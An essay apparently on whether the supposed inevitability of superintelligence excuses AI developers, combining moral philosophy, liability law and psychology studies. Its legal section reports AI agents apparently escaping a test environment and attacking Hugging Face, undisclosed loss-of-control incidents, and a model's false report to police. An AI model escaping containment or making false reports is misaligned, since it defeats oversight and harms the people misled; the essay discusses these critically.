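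Carr defined determinism as the belief that everything has causes and could have happened differently only if some of the causes had been different. People's choices are among those causes, so a determinist can say that if the engineers had chosen otherwise, there might have been no superintelligence. This contradicts the inevitability claim, which is that the outcome would have been the same whatever they chose. Even proof that every choice has a cause would therefore not be evidence that superintelligence is inevitable.

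Carr holds Smith responsible as long as Smith's own personality caused the outburst. Berlin has one good answer, which is that Smith didn't choose his parents or his nerves. Philosophers still argue over whether anyone deserves blame in that case, but that doubt applies to every human action. If it excuses the people who build AI, it also excuses the people who denounce them, so developers can't claim it as an excuse particular to them.

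Carr also shows that an event can have several causes. Jones drives home from a party after drinking too much, in a car with bad brakes, and at a blind corner kills Robinson, who is crossing the road to buy cigarettes. The police might prosecute Jones, someone should talk to the garage that overhauled the car a week earlier, and the road authority should examine the corner. Robinson's smoking was also a cause, but Carr would dismiss it as an explanation because discouraging smoking would not make the roads safer. Competition may likewise be one reason a company skipped its safety tests. Legislators could then change the conditions of competition, as the road authority could change the corner, but the company would still be responsible for skipping the tests, just as Jones is responsible for driving drunk.

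In *Mr Carr's Big Battalions* (1962), his review of the book, Berlin set determinism aside and complained that Carr wrote history from the winners' side. Carr held that people can define the goals of progress only as they advance toward them, and Berlin thought this made every outcome good because it occurred. Whether or not that is fair to Carr, people make the same mistake about technology. Knowing that a technology will come is not a reason to welcome it, still less to help build it.

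### An inevitable outcome without an inevitable act

The American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza use cases like the following to separate an outcome from the act that causes it. Elizabeth fires a missile that destroys a city. If she hadn't, Carla would have fired one with the same result. Elizabeth couldn't have saved the city, but she could have chosen not to fire, and most people would say she is responsible for destroying it.

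Harry Frankfurt, another American philosopher, argued in 1969 that a person can be to blame even for an unavoidable act. In his example, Black wants Jones to commit a crime and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones were about to decide against it, Black would make him do it. Jones decides to commit the crime for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have avoided the crime, yet he seems as guilty as if Black had never existed. As Fischer explains in *Responsibility and Control*, Frankfurt hoped to separate the question of whether determinism leaves people free to do otherwise from the question of whether it leaves them responsible.

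Critics reply that Jones did have an alternative, since he could at least have started to decide the other way. This dispute doesn't matter for AI developers, because they have an alternative even if responsibility requires one. Nobody stands ready to seize control of their minds, and engineers often leave AI companies. It might be inevitable that somebody builds a superintelligence, but that doesn't make it inevitable that any particular person helps to build it.

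Inevitability is a better excuse for people who stood by. In a thought experiment, John sees a child struggling in the sea and walks on because he can't be bothered to help. In one version, from Fischer's *Responsibility Control Omissions*, the child drowns one second later, before John could have reached it. In another, sharks would have eaten John on the way. He behaved badly in both, but Fischer and Ravizza argued in "Responsibility and Inevitability" (1991) that someone in his position is not responsible for failing to save the child, because he couldn't have saved it. A senator who never proposed a ban that was certain to fail could use the same excuse. She may deserve blame for not trying, but not for the singularity. An engineer who trained the system acted, so her case is closer to Elizabeth's.

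The distinction between acting and failing to act may not hold. Philip Swenson's *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions* challenges it by changing the shark case in small steps. First the sharks are in a pen, with somebody ready to open it if John jumps in. Then the sharks are replaced by an irresistible fit of laziness that would come over John if he began to want to help. If John isn't responsible when the sharks are loose, it is hard to find the step at which he becomes responsible, yet the final case is very similar to Jones's. So we may have to blame John more or Jones less. Fischer and Ravizza gave up the simple contrast between acts and omissions in a later book. Blaming Jones less would still do little to excuse the engineer, since she could have turned the job down.

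Peter van Inwagen, who thinks responsibility does require alternatives, holds an opposing principle about facts. As Fischer's *Reply to van Inwagen* describes it, a person is responsible for a fact only if they could once have acted so that it would not have been a fact. Elizabeth could never have prevented somebody from destroying the city, so by this principle she isn't responsible for the fact that somebody did. But she could have avoided destroying it herself, with her own missile, that morning. Brown's *Moral Responsibility and Jointly Determined Consequences* uses a similar distinction to object that some of Fischer and Ravizza's other examples work only for a particular consequence and not for a general one.

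Suppose that a superintelligence was bound to come and that one company built it carelessly. The two principles differ on the inevitability, but they mostly match on the company's role and its carelessness.

| Fact | Can the company be responsible, for Fischer and Ravizza? | For van Inwagen? |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody built a superintelligence | Yes | No |
| This company built it | Yes | Yes |
| It came this year and not later | Yes | Yes, if the company could have delayed it |
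| Nobody had tested it properly | Yes | Yes, if the company could have tested it |

Van Inwagen's principle gives the company an excuse only for the first fact, but people harmed by an untested machine would mostly complain about the last.

Elizabeth and Jones don't know that anyone is waiting to take over. Levy, in *Excusing responsibility for the inevitable*, accepts that inevitability does not normally excuse people, but argues that a person who knows about the substitute might be excused even though she acts freely. AI developers need this exception, since they constantly talk about their rivals. But knowledge seems to excuse an act only when it is the reason for the act. Elizabeth has a defense if she knows that Carla's missile is twice as large and fires her own to spare the suburbs, but not if she always wanted the city gone and was merely pleased to hear about Carla. She also has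 to be right about Carla. A company that says a rival would build the same system by spring is forecasting what other people will do, and it profits from that forecast.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The replaceability argument holds that a person does no wrong by doing something that others would have done anyway. Weizenbaum called it immoral without saying why. Jonathan Glover, a British philosopher, examined it in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975) and was more sympathetic. He thought results matter greatly, and he distrusted people whose main concern is to avoid taking part in a harm that goes ahead anyway. But he also thought that people who say they make no difference often leave out the side effects of their choice. A scientist who turns down a weapons job may encourage another to do the same, and one who accepts makes it easier for the next to accept.

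Bernard Williams published the best-known example in 1973. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he has small children, and he can't find work. An older chemist offers him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the older man points out that refusing won't close the laboratory. The job will go to someone with no scruples, who will probably pursue the research more eagerly. Williams said that a utilitarian, who judges an act only by its results, would think George should obviously accept. Williams thought this left out George's integrity, because each of us has a special responsibility for our own actions that we don't have for other people's.

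Many people at safety-minded AI companies reason, like the older chemist, that it is better to have careful people leading AI development than careless ones. This is a serious argument, but in George's case it works only if he does the job with less zeal than the other man would. If he comes to enjoy the work and turns out to be brilliant at it, he no longer has a reason to be there. A careful company can answer that it adds something George doesn't, such as better testing or published safety research. Those contributions are then its justification, and outsiders can check whether they outweigh how much the company speeds up development.

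British merchants used the replaceability argument to defend the slave trade, saying that foreigners would take over the business if Britain stopped. They were partly right, since Portuguese, Brazilian and Spanish ships carried on the trade for decades after Parliament banned it in 1807. Hardly anyone now thinks this excused the merchants. Abolition was not pointless either, because Britain went on to use treaties and its navy against the remaining traders.

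### What one engineer adds

Numbers make the argument easier to judge. Suppose an engineer's work at an AI company brings the singularity forward by one day. If she had refused the job, there is a nine in ten chance that the company would have hired someone equally good. On average, her decision to accept therefore advances the date by

0.1 × 24 hours = 2.4 hours

Each person gets the singularity only 2.4 hours sooner, but across some eight billion people that adds up to 19.2 billion hours, or about 2.2 million years of human life.

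Whether those years count in her favor depends on what the singularity does. If AI were about to end most deaths, then at 60 million deaths a year she would save about 16,000 people. If it were about to kill everyone, she would take 2.4 hours of life from each person, a total of more than 27,000 eighty-year lifetimes.

The harm could be larger, because the lost time might have been enough to prevent the disaster. Suppose again that learning to control such a machine is equally likely to take any time up to twenty years, or 7,305 days, and that everyone dies if researchers don't finish first. A day's difference then decides the matter with a probability of 1 in 7,305. Her tenth of a day has a 1 in 73,050 chance of doing so, and

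8,000,000,000 / 73,050 ≈ 110,000 deaths

on average. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher who wrote a famous chapter on mistakes in moral arithmetic, included the habit of ignoring very small chances among them. When enough people are at risk, a tiny chance can matter more than anything else a person does at work.

One day is a generous estimate for a single engineer, but if she advanced the date by only an hour before allowing for replacement, the expected toll would still be more than 4,500. The nine-in-ten figure is also uncertain. If her replacement leaves a rival company to take the job, the rival slows down. And even if each of a thousand engineers would be easy to replace, replacing all of them may not be, since their replacements would come from the same small pool.

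People who believe in inevitability usually admit only to bringing the date forward. Barnett and colleagues write that the only real choice is whether to "hasten" the revolution or wait for others to start it. Drago accuses them of using inevitability to clear people of blame for accelerating a harmful technology. The accusation isn't quite fair, because Barnett and colleagues think the technology will do far more good than harm and are proud to speed it up. But anyone who deserves credit for making a cure arrive sooner is also responsible if they do the same for a disaster.

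A developer who says "we only hasten it" concedes control over the timing and therefore responsibility for it. Murder also only hastens a death that would have come eventually, and no court accepts this as a defense. Carr thought that to say an accident "merely accelerates or retards" history without altering it "is to juggle with words." Lenin's death at 53, for instance, changed what happened next even if the revolution was inevitable.

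### Harm that many people do together

Glover imagined a hundred hungry bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bowl. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit says he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover answers by dividing the harm. Each bean counts as a hundredth of a lunch, so a bandit who takes a hundred beans has taken a whole lunch.

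Dividing responsibility among contributors doesn't work when each contribution is enough by itself. Parfit described two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, but if that excused them both, nobody would have killed him. Stump and Fischer discuss a case of Ravizza's in which Betty sets off an avalanche that buries a camp, while a boulder kicked loose by a goat would have caused the same destruction at the same time. Betty might offer the same excuse, but they hold that she is at least partly responsible.

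Parfit's solution was that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if that act alone makes no difference. To find whose acts belong in the set, he looked for the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm if all of them had acted differently. For superintelligence, the group might be half a dozen companies with their investors, and perhaps two governments. If no single member could have prevented the harm because many teams were pursuing the same invention, responsibility only moves from one company to several. Anyone who says the members would never agree is predicting how they will behave.

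The members can still say that they had no way to act as one. Carolina Sartorio's *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* considers a version of this excuse that is harder to answer. A chemical plant will explode unless two workers in separate rooms each press a button at the same time, but each keeps reading a magazine. Neither could have prevented the explosion alone, since the other didn't press, yet Sartorio argues that a person can be responsible for an outcome that he or she did not cause. Two companies that each decline to slow down because the other won't are in a similar position. Unlike the workers, each has good evidence that the other won't act, which strengthens its excuse. But the companies can also talk to each other, which weakens it. A company that proposed a joint slowdown and accepted inspectors has a much better defense than one that lobbied against both.

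In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a related difficulty, which he called the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say, even in principle, who is responsible for the result. Thompson still wanted to hold officials responsible, judging each by what they did and knew rather than blaming the person at the top for everything or the group as a whole. This is easier at AI companies than in most governments, because the companies record who approved a training run and who reviewed a test.

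Judges have ways to assign liability when nobody can divide a harm among the people who may have caused it. In a 1948 California case, two hunters fired toward a companion at the same time, and a pellet struck him in the eye. He couldn't prove whose it was. The state's supreme court held both men liable unless one of them could show that he hadn't done it. Both had been careless, and the court saw no reason why the injured man should go uncompensated because he couldn't tell which of them had hit him.

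### Machines that nobody can predict

AI may make it even harder to hold people responsible for harm. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn as they run create a "responsibility gap." We hold a manufacturer responsible because it knows what its product will do and can change it. Nobody can fully predict a machine that rewrites its own rules from experience, so Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame its makers or users for what it does. Since the machine can't be blamed either, nobody can be held responsible.

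Matthias was right that makers can't predict each of a learning machine's actions. But people who keep tigers can't predict whom a tiger will bite, and in many places the law makes them pay for the injury however careful they were. Knowing that an animal is unpredictable and dangerous is a reason to contain it better. There is a real gap in responsibility when a machine does a kind of harm that nobody had grounds to expect, but it closes as each incident makes the next one easier to foresee. In 2004 almost nobody had seen a learning machine attack another company's computers, but by December 2026 developers had reason to expect that it could happen.

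Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes another possibility: instead of a gap in responsibility, people may blame whoever was nearest to the accident, as they blamed the driver in Tempe. Elish also studied Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the airplane. They made terrible mistakes, but engineers and airlines had built a system that left them with little practice flying by hand at that height and then required them to do it in an emergency. In an AI company, the equivalent might be an on-call engineer who misses one alert among thousands. She may deserve some blame, but so may the manager who decided that one engineer was enough.

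### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. No court has ruled on the case. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects "science fiction fantasies" about rogue machines and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable." The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment with exploitable flaws and without proper oversight, and that it left out or removed the safeguards it builds into its public models. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

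Foreseeability is the law's main answer to the responsibility gap. Courts generally ask whether a careful person would have expected roughly this kind of harm, not whether anyone could have predicted the exact sequence of events. The complaint can therefore treat the models' unpredictability as a point against OpenAI. The state alleges that the company was "well aware" that its models do not behave predictably, and that it had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. OpenAI may have had a good reason to remove the safeguards, since a tester can't measure a model's full capabilities while they are in place. But removing them is also a reason to check that the test environment can contain the model before the test begins.

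People who call a disaster inevitable put themselves in an awkward legal position, because in arguing that nobody could have avoided the harm, they also admit that they expected it.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also pointed to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. A US appeals court rejected an argument like the first one in a shipping case. In 1928 two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios to pick up weather reports. Most tugs didn't carry reliable sets, but the court held the owners liable anyway, and Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag in adopting available precautions.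 California is suing under different laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, but the reasoning applies to any company whose defense is that its competitors are no better.

Bonta put his view bluntly at a press conference. "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," he said, as quoted by Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*. The case may turn on duller matters, such as what OpenAI told the public. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that the company admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27. The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two OpenAI entities, the penalty would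 be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which a company of OpenAI's size would hardly notice. A court could count violations in other ways that produce a much larger sum. The state is also asking for any profits that came from the alleged violations and for an order that OpenAI change its practices, either of which would matter more.

Choosing whom to sue involves a judgment about how responsibility is shared. California named the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees as defendants. Florida had sued in June over alleged harms from ChatGPT, including harms to children, and the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) lists Altman personally as a defendant. Suing a chief executive makes it harder for him to escape blame because many other people were involved, but it can also leave him taking the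 blame for a board, investors and staff who all wanted to go faster.

In November, four nonprofit and advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a single lawsuit. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents at more than one of the companies, including a false report that an Anthropic model made to the Philadelphia police. If the groups can prove their case, OpenAI's complaint about being singled out loses its force. A court order binding all five companies would also weaken each one's claim that a rival would take its place, although any of them could still argue that Chinese developers would.

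## How belief in inevitability changes blame and behaviour

Any of the five companies may yet argue in court that somebody else would have built the same systems. O'Sullivan and other critics suspect that repeatedly hearing that AI is inevitable makes people more willing to accept this excuse and less willing to try to change anything. A researcher could test the suspicion about blame fairly cheaply by telling some volunteers that superintelligence will come whatever anyone does, and others that it is likely but governments could stop it. Both groups would then say how much they blame a company whose system did harm. With about 400 people in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting even a small effect.

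As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published that experiment. Researchers have tested related ideas, some on subjects far from AI, such as speed limits.

| Suspected effect | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Calling AI an agent moves blame from one person to another | Shown in some experiments, absent in the largest |
| People blame someone more if he had an alternative | Shown for people who use AI, inferred for companies that build it |
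| Calling AI inevitable makes people blame its builders less | Not tested |
| Believing in determinism makes people cheat | Reported in 2008, not confirmed since |
| People warm to an outcome once it seems certain | Shown for elections and local laws, inferred for AI |
| Believing that AI is coming makes companies race to build it | Supported by past races and one email, not tested |
| Warnings of catastrophe make people act | Shown for opinions, hardly tested for actions |

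### Who gets the blame when AI does something

*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) examines whether the way people talk about AI changes whom they hold responsible. It uses the case of *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait that Christie's sold for $432,500 in October 2018 and said an algorithm had created. Obvious, the Paris collective that chose, printed and marketed the picture, got all the money, though it had apparently used code that Robbie Barrat, then 19, had put online.

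About 320 people on Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, read a story about a similar artwork. One version presented the AI as an artist's tool, and the other as an artist itself. Readers of the second version held the AI more responsible and the human artist less, as critics of such language would expect. The effect was modest. In a random pair of readers, one from each version, the reader of the second version would hold the artist less responsible about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

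But those readers also held the technologist who wrote the learning algorithm more responsible, by about the same amount. An AI company is more like the technologist than the artist, so this result suggests that it would attract blame by calling its product an agent.

A later experiment weakly suggested the opposite. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.," a program whose advice put several people in the hospital and killed one. Some read that the program "made an error." Others read that the company had created a program and that a dangerous recommendation "was generated." On a scale of 1 to 100, the first group rated the company's responsibility at 72 on average, and the second rated it at 69. Describing the program as an agent reduced the company's rated responsibility, as predicted, only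 in a statistical model that adjusted for the students' experience with AI. Because the result depends on that adjustment and the sample was small, it needs to be replicated.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test, and it found almost no effect. In the study, 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, written with or without human-like terms, and then judged who was responsible for harm in several unrelated scenarios. When the researchers pooled the two technologies, the evidence favored no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including all those on responsibility. This result may be compatible with that of Epstein and colleagues, who changed the description of the event that people judged. Wording may affect how people judge the incident it describes without changing how they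 judge unrelated ones.

Hou and colleagues also had 97 people read warnings that AI might soon rival nuclear weapons. If talk of catastrophe drew attention away from the people who build AI, these readers should have held developers less responsible afterward. The results were about three times as likely if readers' views of developers' responsibility had stayed the same as they were if those views had changed, which is mild evidence against such a shift.

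Blame seems to depend more on whether someone had an alternative than on wording. Meyers and colleagues report seven experiments with 1,838 people in EASP's *Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (2026), the program of a conference for European social psychologists. The experiments covered self-driving cars, surgery, radiology and investing. People blamed a human much more for the AI's mistake if he could have switched to a manual mode, even though he had not done so. By the same comparison as before, a person who read about the manual mode would assign more blame about 72 percent of the time. When the human had that option, participants were also more likely to imagine him preventing the harm and to see him as its cause.

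This is the best reason to expect belief in inevitability to reduce blame, since the belief makes alternatives harder to imagine. But Meyers and colleagues studied people who use AI, not companies that build it. A company could have declined to build AI even if a rival was certain to go ahead, and no experiment shows whether the public recognises this.

People don't automatically excuse someone because a machine was involved. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* describes an experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. British participants blamed a person more for harmful writing if he had used a language model than if he had written it unaided.

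FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) found that Americans were less likely to think AI can function without humans after reading that people choose the data, write the programs and interpret the results. It recommends using this explanation. The institute ran three survey experiments with 7,867 adults, but finished them in March 2023, before companies were selling agents that work for hours unattended. It also did not measure whether readers went on to blame anyone.

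### Determinism and cheating

The best-known evidence that fatalism makes people behave badly comes from the psychologists Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler. In 2008 they gave half of a group of 30 students a passage by the biologist Francis Crick that called free will an illusion, and the other half a Crick passage on another subject. The students then did 20 sums on a computer that, because of a supposed glitch, would show each answer unless they pressed the space bar. Those who had read that free will is an illusion let the answer appear 14 times on average, and the others just under 10 times. In a second experiment, students who had read statements supporting determinism paid themselves more for correct answers on a test they marked themselves.

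Later researchers mostly failed to reproduce this. A replication of the first experiment with 58 people found a much smaller difference, which chance could explain. In 2020 Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues reported five studies with about 2,500 people and described their efforts as largely unsuccessful. Oliver Genschow and colleagues then combined the results of 145 experiments, most of them unpublished. They found that arguments against free will slightly weakened people's belief in it, but found no evidence of an effect on behavior.

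A short text may change beliefs too little to affect what people do, so these failures don't prove that a lifelong fatalist behaves like everyone else. Even if the experiments had replicated, they would be poor evidence about AI, because Crick's readers learned that their own choices have causes, which is different from learning that an event will happen whatever they choose.

### Accepting what seems certain

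Research on how people adjust to expected outcomes is closer to the critics' concern. Just before the 2000 American presidential election, Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost gave nearly 300 people different estimates of each candidate's chances. Democrats and Republicans found a candidate more desirable when they thought he was more likely to win, even if they opposed him. People with no party affiliation did not. Kay and colleagues found similar results when they told about 200 students that a change in tuition fees was more or less likely.

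A 2012 study by Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons suggests that people may respond differently to a change they think is certain than to one they think is only likely. People who read that a lower speed limit was definitely coming supported it more than a comparison group did, while those who read that it was probably coming but might still fail supported it less. If people respond to AI the same way, calling superintelligence inevitable would reduce opposition, while calling it likely would increase it.

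In a 2018 study, Laurin examined reactions to real events. San Franciscans became more favorable to a ban on selling plastic water bottles once it took effect. After Ontario banned smoking on restaurant patios, smokers remembered having done less of it there. People who disliked Donald Trump warmed to him slightly after his inauguration. People had known about each change in advance, but their attitudes shifted more when it happened. If the same is true of the singularity, an announcement that it has begun, such as Altman's in July, would win more acceptance than a forecast, but nobody has tested this.

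Researchers have retested these findings much less than those on free will. The findings also concern things people could see for themselves, such as a new president, which is not yet true of a superintelligence.

### Experiments on forecasts about AI

A few recent studies have given people forecasts about AI, though none told them AI was unavoidable. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told different groups of Americans that experts expected job-threatening AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that people given the earliest date were not significantly more alarmed than those given the latest, and that their views on policy hardly changed.

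*"There is Nothing We Can Do" for Some* (2025) found more of an effect in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Participants who answered questions implying that an AI revolution was near felt less control over events than those asked about things like their favorite meal, but were about as confident in their own abilities. The effect was greatest among disadvantaged people. However, the experiment did not check whether the questions had made anyone expect a revolution. Another group, which answered questions about other new technologies, was on average four years younger than the rest, so it is hard to tell whether AI in particular caused the effect.

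High school students in Germany have expressed a similar feeling in interviews. Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff (2026), in *When the future feels foreclosed*, call it "AI resignation" and connect it with the story that AI is inevitable. Interviews can show how resignation feels, but they can't show that the story caused it. Teenagers who depend on AI for homework might feel resigned without ever hearing that AI is inevitable.

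Talk of an AI race seems to affect policy indirectly, by making people more tolerant of deregulation. Pierce Veitch and colleagues, in the same EASP program, told people in the United States, Britain and Australia about the threat of AI from rival countries. In experiments with 762 people, the warning made them feel more threatened but did not increase their stated support for deregulating AI. In another experiment, with 595 people, it made them more willing to tolerate a government that revoked its AI rules, which is often all the public backing a government needs to do so.

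The Senate hearings suggest why politicians might find the belief attractive. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* argues that assuming AI is inevitable "makes the job of legislating easier." It also notes that Senator Blumenthal thought a pause impossible even though he knew many experts had asked for one. A transcript can't show whether he would have supported a pause if he had thought it possible.

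### Moore's law as a plan

A forecast can also change the future directly. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and gave the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers hear it will fail and withdraw their money. Moore's law is the usual example in technology. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a chemist who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years.

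Making a new generation of chips takes lenses, chemicals and machines from many companies, and one late supplier can delay the others. From the early 1990s American chipmakers therefore published a shared roadmap, which later became international. They used the expected rate of improvement to work out what each part of the industry would need and by when, and marked in red the problems that nobody yet knew how to solve. Each company also knew that its rivals were aiming for the same dates, so it tried to be early. Moore came to call his law a self-fulfilling prophecy.

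boyd (2024), in *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, describes something similar at NASA, where scientists plan a mission as if its future were settled. This keeps a team together through years of uncertain budgets. The researcher danah boyd otherwise dislikes deterministic thinking, but accepts that such plans help people to achieve difficult things.

We can't measure how much Moore's law contributed to progress in chips, because there was no chip industry working without the forecast to compare against. Physics also limited what planning could achieve. The 2001 roadmap expected processors to run at more than 11 gigahertz by 2010, but they stayed below 4 because faster ones would have overheated. So a shared belief can speed up a technology only if the technology is feasible. And if superintelligence arrived because companies had planned around a forecast of it, their choices would have brought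 it about, which contradicts the claim that it was coming whatever they chose.

### Races against rivals who were not racing

In the race game, a developer's best choice can depend on what it expects the other to do, so a mistaken expectation alone can start a race. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working toward an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission months earlier and Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time for the war, and Germany's program stayed small, while the United States spent about two billion dollars on its own.

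In late 1944 American investigators read captured papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left the project because his reason for joining no longer applied. Almost all his colleagues stayed, and the following August the United States used the bomb against Japan. Some German physicists in British captivity at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima, because they thought they had been ahead.

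The "missile gap" followed a similar course. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence forecast that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning them out like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing the gap. By September 1961, satellite photographs had reduced the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the real number was probably four. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

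These cases show that false beliefs about a rival can drive a race, and that correcting those beliefs may come too late to stop it. They don't show that a belief in inevitability has the same effect. Americans in 1939 feared that Germany would get the bomb, not that some country inevitably would.

### Belief as a reason to build

Fisher and Severini apply this reasoning to AI, arguing that people who think human-level AI is inevitable are under immense pressure to get it first. If it does become inevitable, they expect the main cause to be that enough of the strongest competitors already believed it was. They think more doubt about such forecasts would leave governments and companies more freedom to choose.

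They offer little evidence for this. They cite Vinge's argument about competitive advantage, but have no data on what companies believed or whether those with stronger beliefs invested more. They also don't separate the belief that AI is inevitable from the belief that it is valuable. Suppose that being first is worth $10 trillion to a company and that racing costs $100 billion. If the technology is possible at all, racing raises the company's chance of being first by 10 percentage points. Let q be the probability that it is possible. Racing pays when

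q × 0.1 × $10 trillion > $100 billion, that is, when q > 10 percent

A company that went from being certain of a singularity to thinking it had a 50% chance would still race. It would need very strong doubts about the forecast before it felt less pressure to race, but doubts about the size of the prize, or about keeping control of it, might reduce that pressure sooner.

Better evidence for their argument is an email Altman sent to Musk in May 2015, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not." He wrote that "if it's going to happen anyway," it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." They announced OpenAI that December. Altman was also pitching to a rich man who already distrusted Google, and nobody knows what Altman would have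 done if he had thought AI could be stopped. But he wrote the email before OpenAI existed, so he was not making up an excuse afterward.

### Warnings that lead people to act

Forecasts of disaster may have the opposite effect and make people try to prevent it. The 97 people who read the warnings in Hou and colleagues' experiment became clearly more negative about AI's effect on society. They also seemed to lose confidence in safety testing, but that result is less certain because they were asked different questions about testing before and after the reading. The results were inconclusive on whether the warnings changed their views about humans losing control of AI.

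Extinction appears to be a poor subject for an AI campaign. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which messages about AI's environmental harm increased support for regulation and messages about its environmental benefits reduced it.

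Warnings of catastrophe may be more persuasive when they come last. In July and August 2026, a consulting firm held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to show their reactions as they listened. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), all of them responded well to a message that began with jobs and harm to children, moved to the attack on Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophe. Focus groups are small, and a good reaction to a message doesn't show how someone will vote.

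Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that developers canceled a record number of data centers in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance. Talk of inevitability has evidently not made these communities passive, although neighbors often object to a data center's noise, power use and water use, whatever they think of superintelligence.

In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined research on health warnings, covering 248 samples and more than 27,000 people, and found that frightening messages had a modest effect on attitudes, intentions and behavior. The messages worked better when they also told people they could do something about the danger. If this applies to AI, a warning that includes a treaty or a law to support should achieve more than one that calls disaster inevitable.

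It can be hard to prove that a warning worked. In the late 1990s, programmers warned that computers would fail on January 1, 2000, because many stored only the last two digits of the year. Governments and companies spent roughly $300 billion on repairs, and very little failed. But little failed in Italy either, even though it had prepared much less, so some of the spending was probably unnecessary.

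Warnings can also attract people to the thing they are meant to prevent. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about AI, had probably done more than anyone else to speed up its development. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject and helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took general AI seriously. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but DeepMind's founders did meet one of their first investors, Peter Thiel, through a conference on the singularity that Yudkowsky had helped start.
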